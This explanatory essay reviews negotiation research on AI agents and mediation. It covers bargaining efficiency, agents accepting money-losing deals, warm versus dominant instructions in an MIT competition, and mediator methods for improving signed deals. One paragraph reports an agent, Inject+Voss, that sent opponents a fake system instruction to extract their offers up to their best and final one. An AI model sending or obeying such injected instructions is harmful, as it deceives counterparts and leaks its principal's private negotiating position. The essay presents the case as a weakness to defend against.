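These agents had an easier task than those in AgenticPay. Only the quantity can make a contract inefficient, because the payment just divides the gain, and the prompts explained how to calculate profits. Small mistakes about quantity also reduce profit only slightly. Each unit costs 30 to make and sells for 60. If high demand follows a normal distribution with the study's average of 80 units and standard deviation of 10, the best order is 80, but an order of 70 still achieves about 95% of the maximum expected profit.

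The agents took 2.98 rounds on average, compared with 1.25 for ideally rational bargainers. According to their prompts, a deal lost value with every round, by up to 60% for one side in some conditions. After this loss, the agents kept only 66.2% of the possible gain, while rational bargainers would have kept 96.4%. But a round between two programs takes seconds, so in practice the delay might cost a firm very little. Liang and Xu describe the 66.2% figure as a stress test.

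The efficiency figures also don't show how the gain was split between buyer and seller, which differed widely between models. When models negotiated with copies of themselves, buyers got 40% of the gain on average with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's. A firm that chose a model only for its efficiency could lose a good deal of money by using it in the role where it gets the smaller share.

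Bargaining over price alone tests only the ability to divide a gain. In *LLM Rationalis?*, Shah, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) compared four language models with people in such negotiations. People adapted to the situation and their opponent, while the models tended to anchor at one end of the range of possible deals, regardless of how strong their position was.

### Agreements that someone should have refused

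In Liang and Xu's study, the weakest models accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations, despite instructions in their prompts to refuse such contracts. The middle group did so in 0.6% of negotiations, and the strongest never did. A firm can guard against this by having a separate program calculate the profit before an agent signs.

The problem can be much worse with more parties. In *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough*, Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues (2026) had five agents negotiate five issues with four options each. A deal needed four of the five votes, and one agent secretly wanted the talks to fail. They tested some models with reasoning, in which the model works through a problem before answering, and some without. They called an agreement invalid if an agent accepted less than its reservation value.

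| Model | Agreement rate | Invalid agreement rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-Mini, without reasoning | 99.5% | 67.8% |
| GPT-5.4-Mini, with reasoning | 95.5% | 14.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, with reasoning | 94.5% | 0.5% |
| Grok-4.1-Fast, without reasoning | 66.5% | 45.9% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash, with reasoning | 47.0% | 0% |
| Grok-4.1-Fast, with reasoning | 41.5% | 0% |

GPT-5.4-Mini without reasoning would rank first on agreement rate alone, but it also made the most invalid agreements. With reasoning, Grok agreed less often but stopped accepting deals worse for it than walking away. DeepSeek's result suggests that a model can be cautious without losing many agreements.

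### Which agents create value

*Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues, 2025) describes the largest experiment on negotiating agents, a competition run from MIT with more than 180,000 negotiations. People from over 40 countries wrote instructions for agents, which then negotiated with one another. Some negotiations were about a single price, and others were about rental or employment contracts, where agents could create value by trading one issue against another. A language model rated each set of instructions for warmth (friendliness and empathy) and dominance (assertiveness).

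Across all the contract negotiations, warm agents created more value. But when Vaccaro and colleagues excluded failed negotiations, warmth no longer had a significant effect on value creation. In negotiations that ended in a deal, warm agents earned fewer points than cold agents. Their advantage in value creation came from reaching agreement more often, and there is no sign that they found better packages. Dominant agents earned more when they reached a deal, but they also tended to have longer conversations, which often ended without one.

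Looking only at completed deals can also mislead. If warm agents reach agreement with difficult opponents whom other agents abandon, the warm agents' deals will include more hard cases. The people who wrote warm instructions may also have differed in other ways from those who wrote cold ones, so the results don't prove that adding friendly language to an agent's instructions would improve its deals.

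MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026), issued when the study appeared in PNAS, describes some of the agents. The Art of the Deal had instructions to use ruthless tactics, and its counterparts often walked away. Therapist 2.0 had instructions to build rapport and use what it learned to get as much value as possible. It was good at reaching deals, creating value and claiming value. The overall winner, NegoMate, prepared for each negotiation by working out how much each issue mattered to it and when it should walk away.

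An agent called Inject+Voss did well by sending its opponents a fake system instruction. The message asked them to list three offers, from their opening offer to their best and final one, and promised that Inject+Voss would not see the answer. Any procedure that asks an agent about its preferences therefore needs a way to keep the answers from the other side.

### Improving a deal after signing it

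A deal that falls short of the frontier doesn't have to be final. In 1985 Raiffa proposed what he called a post-settlement settlement, in which the parties ask a third party to look for something better after they have reached a deal. The procedure has four steps:

1. The parties sign their deal, which remains in force unless both agree to replace it.
2. Each party privately tells the third party about its preferences.
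3. The third party looks for packages that both would prefer and proposes one.
4. Each party accepts or refuses. If either refuses, the signed deal stands.

If A and B have signed the even split, each can count on 50, so each party's reservation value rises from 0 to 50. The third party can choose from the five offers in the first table. It would probably propose (1, 0.5, 0), which gives each party 15 more. B would prefer (1, 0, 0), but A would gain nothing from it and might not bother to change the contract.

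A signed deal makes it safer to be open, because A can reveal its weights without risking the 50 it already has. But the parties still disagree about how to divide the improvement, so they may still hold back information. Suppose the issues are divisible and the third party maximises the Nash product, measuring each party's gain from the signed deal. If both parties are honest, it proposes (1, 0.5, 0). If B claims that its weights are 40, 30 and 30 instead of 20, 30 and 50, the third party overestimates what B loses by giving up issue 1 and proposes about (1, 0.17, 0), which gives A a gain of 5 and B a real gain of 25.

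With only three options per issue, the same lie could backfire. The offer (1, 0.5, 0) would seem to be worth 45 to B, less than the signed deal, and none of the 27 offers would appear to make both parties strictly better off. The two parties might then keep the even split, and B would miss a gain of 15.

The parties may also bargain harder over the first deal if they expect to improve it later. If they sign (1, 0.5, 0.5), which is worth 75 to A and 40 to B, the third party will propose (1, 1, 0), worth 80 and 50. A would end up with 15 more than if the parties had signed the even split. Expecting a later improvement might also make them less honest while they negotiate the first deal. The procedure may therefore work best when the parties adopt it only after they have signed and don't expect to use it again in their next negotiation.

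### A mediator with incomplete information

Parties may be unable or unwilling to give a mediator exact weights. Sarabando, Dias and Vetschera (2012), in *Mediation with Incomplete Information*, show how to improve a deal using mostly the offers that led to it. Their mediator assumes that each party prefers its own earlier offers to its later ones, and prefers the final deal to any earlier offer from the other side. The mediator can also ask a party a few questions about which packages it finds equally good. Each offer or answer rules out some possible weights, much as a user's ranking does in the program by Tsimpoukis and colleagues.

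The mediator can look for packages that are better for both parties under every remaining set of weights, pick one set near the middle and treat it as correct, or draw many sets at random and count how often each package does well. The first method never wrongly identifies a package as an improvement, but it may find none. The other two usually produce a recommendation, but that recommendation may be wrong.

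Sarabando and colleagues test the methods on an example from Raiffa. A builder called Nelson and a retail chain called Amstore negotiate the price, design and completion time of a new store. There are 70 possible packages, and the parties have settled on the first one in this table.

| Package | Price | Design | Days | Nelson's utility | Amstore's utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The deal they reached | $11,500 | Improved | 21 | 63 | 54 |
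| Package 39 | $11,000 | Basic | 23 | 75 | 61 |
| Package 25 | $10,500 | Basic | 23 | 60 | 76 |

Six of the 70 packages are better for both parties than their deal. Package 39 has the largest joint gain of the six, at 136 compared with 117 for the deal. Package 25 also has a joint gain of 136, but Nelson would refuse it because it is worth 3 points less to him than the deal.

The mediator in this test knew how the parties scored the options on each issue, but not how they weighted the issues. It also had the sequence of offers and four statements that one package was about as good as another. The researchers drew 5,000 sets of weights that fitted this information. In every draw, package 39 was better for both parties than the deal, and it was also the choice with weights near the middle. But among the improvements, package 25 had the largest joint gain in 59% of the draws, compared with 38%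 for package 39. A mediator who proposed the package that most often had the largest joint gain would have chosen package 25, which Nelson would refuse.

If the parties refuse package 25, the mediator learns that it was not better than the deal for both of them. In the draws where that was true, package 39 was the best improvement 92% of the time, so the mediator would probably find it on the second attempt. In simulations by Sarabando and colleagues, the offers alone often contained too little information for reliable recommendations, but a few direct statements of preference made the results much better.

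A party could refuse a good proposal in the hope of getting a better one. Suppose A and B have signed the even split and B refuses (1, 0.5, 0), although it would gain 15. The mediator would conclude that B cares more about issue 1 than issue 3, when B actually cares more about issue 3, and might suggest packages that give B more of issue 1. Sarabando and colleagues argue that such false refusals are likely to harm the party that makes them. B might still get a better proposal, though, because some of the weights that fit its refusal would lead the mediator to propose (1, 0, 0).

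The same approach can help parties who have not yet reached a deal. The mediator takes the latest offer from each side and looks for packages that each party prefers to the other's offer. In an earlier deadlock, A proposed (0, 1, 1) and B proposed (0, 0, 1), each worth 20 to the other side. A mediator looking for packages worth more than 20 to both could find (1, 0.5, 0). The mediator would also need a rule for choosing among the candidates. Picking the largest joint gain would not identify a single package, because (1, 0, 0), (1, 0.5, 0) and (1, 1, 0) all total 130. Sarabando and colleagues also suggest a rule similar to Kalai and Smorodinsky's, which would select (1, 0.5, 0).

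### Searching when issues interact

Mediators face a harder search when the value of one issue depends on another. Suppose a supplier and a shop can include or leave out overnight delivery, special packaging and weekend staff. Their combined values, in money, are:

| Term | Without overnight delivery | With overnight delivery |
|---|---|---|
| Overnight delivery itself | | −5 |
| Special packaging | 2 | 6 |
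| Weekend staff | −1 | 4 |

A mediator who changes one term at a time would add the packaging, for a joint gain of 2, and then stop, because adding either overnight delivery or weekend staff next would reduce the gain to 1, although adding both would raise it to 5.

*Using utility graphs to search for Pareto-optimal outcomes* shows how a mediator can avoid this trap without trying every package. *Using utility graphs to search for Pareto-optimal outcomes* covers issues with two options each, and represents them as points in a network. A line joins two issues if the value of one depends on the other for at least one of the parties. In the example, overnight delivery is joined to packaging and to weekend staff, which are not joined to each other. The mediator can therefore treat overnight delivery as a connecting issue and search as follows:

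1. Leave overnight delivery out and decide separately on packaging and staff. The best choice is packaging alone, for a total of 2.
2. Include overnight delivery and decide separately again. Both are now worth including, for a total of 5.
3. Keep the better of the two results.

The saving is small with three issues but grows quickly. If one connecting issue links a group of four issues with a group of three, the mediator needs 48 evaluations instead of 256. With ten issues in each group, it needs 4,096 instead of about 2.1 million. In general, the number of evaluations is

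2^c × (2^g1 + 2^g2 + …)

where c is the number of connecting issues and g1, g2 and so on are the sizes of the groups. The result has the largest possible joint gain, so it is efficient, and the parties can use a payment to share the gain.

If the mediator uses too few groups, each one is too large to search, but adding groups also adds connecting issues, and each of those doubles the work. For networks of 1,000 issues, the researchers found that about 40 groups of 25 worked best. They identified the connecting issues with hMETIS, a program that engineers use to divide electronic circuits.

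The pattern of links makes a large difference. In experiments with 50 issues and 50 links, the researchers compared random networks with small-world networks, where most links join neighbouring issues, and scale-free networks, where a few issues have most of the links.

| Type of network | Connecting issues | Average number of evaluations |
|---|---|---|
| Scale-free | 2–4 | 60,669 |
| Small-world | 4–5 | 142,336 |
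| Random | 8–10 | 806,912 |

Trying every package would take about 1.1 quadrillion evaluations. But even 60,669 questions are far too many for a person, so the method is practical only if the parties are programs that can answer instantly. A mediator can keep the parties' utilities private by asking which of two packages they prefer instead of asking for exact values, but this took 4 to 5.5 times as many questions in the experiments. The method also assumes that the mediator knows which issues interact and that the parties answer honestly.

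The researchers suggest that the method could handle scale-free networks of up to 10,000 issues, because connecting issues make up only about 2.5% of the total. At 10,000 issues, that is still 250 connecting issues. Trying every combination of 250 two-option issues is impossible, so a mediator would have to divide the problem again, for example by applying the method repeatedly to smaller parts of the network. Dense networks are harder still, because if nearly every issue affects every other, there is no good place to divide the network and the mediator has to search almost all the packages.
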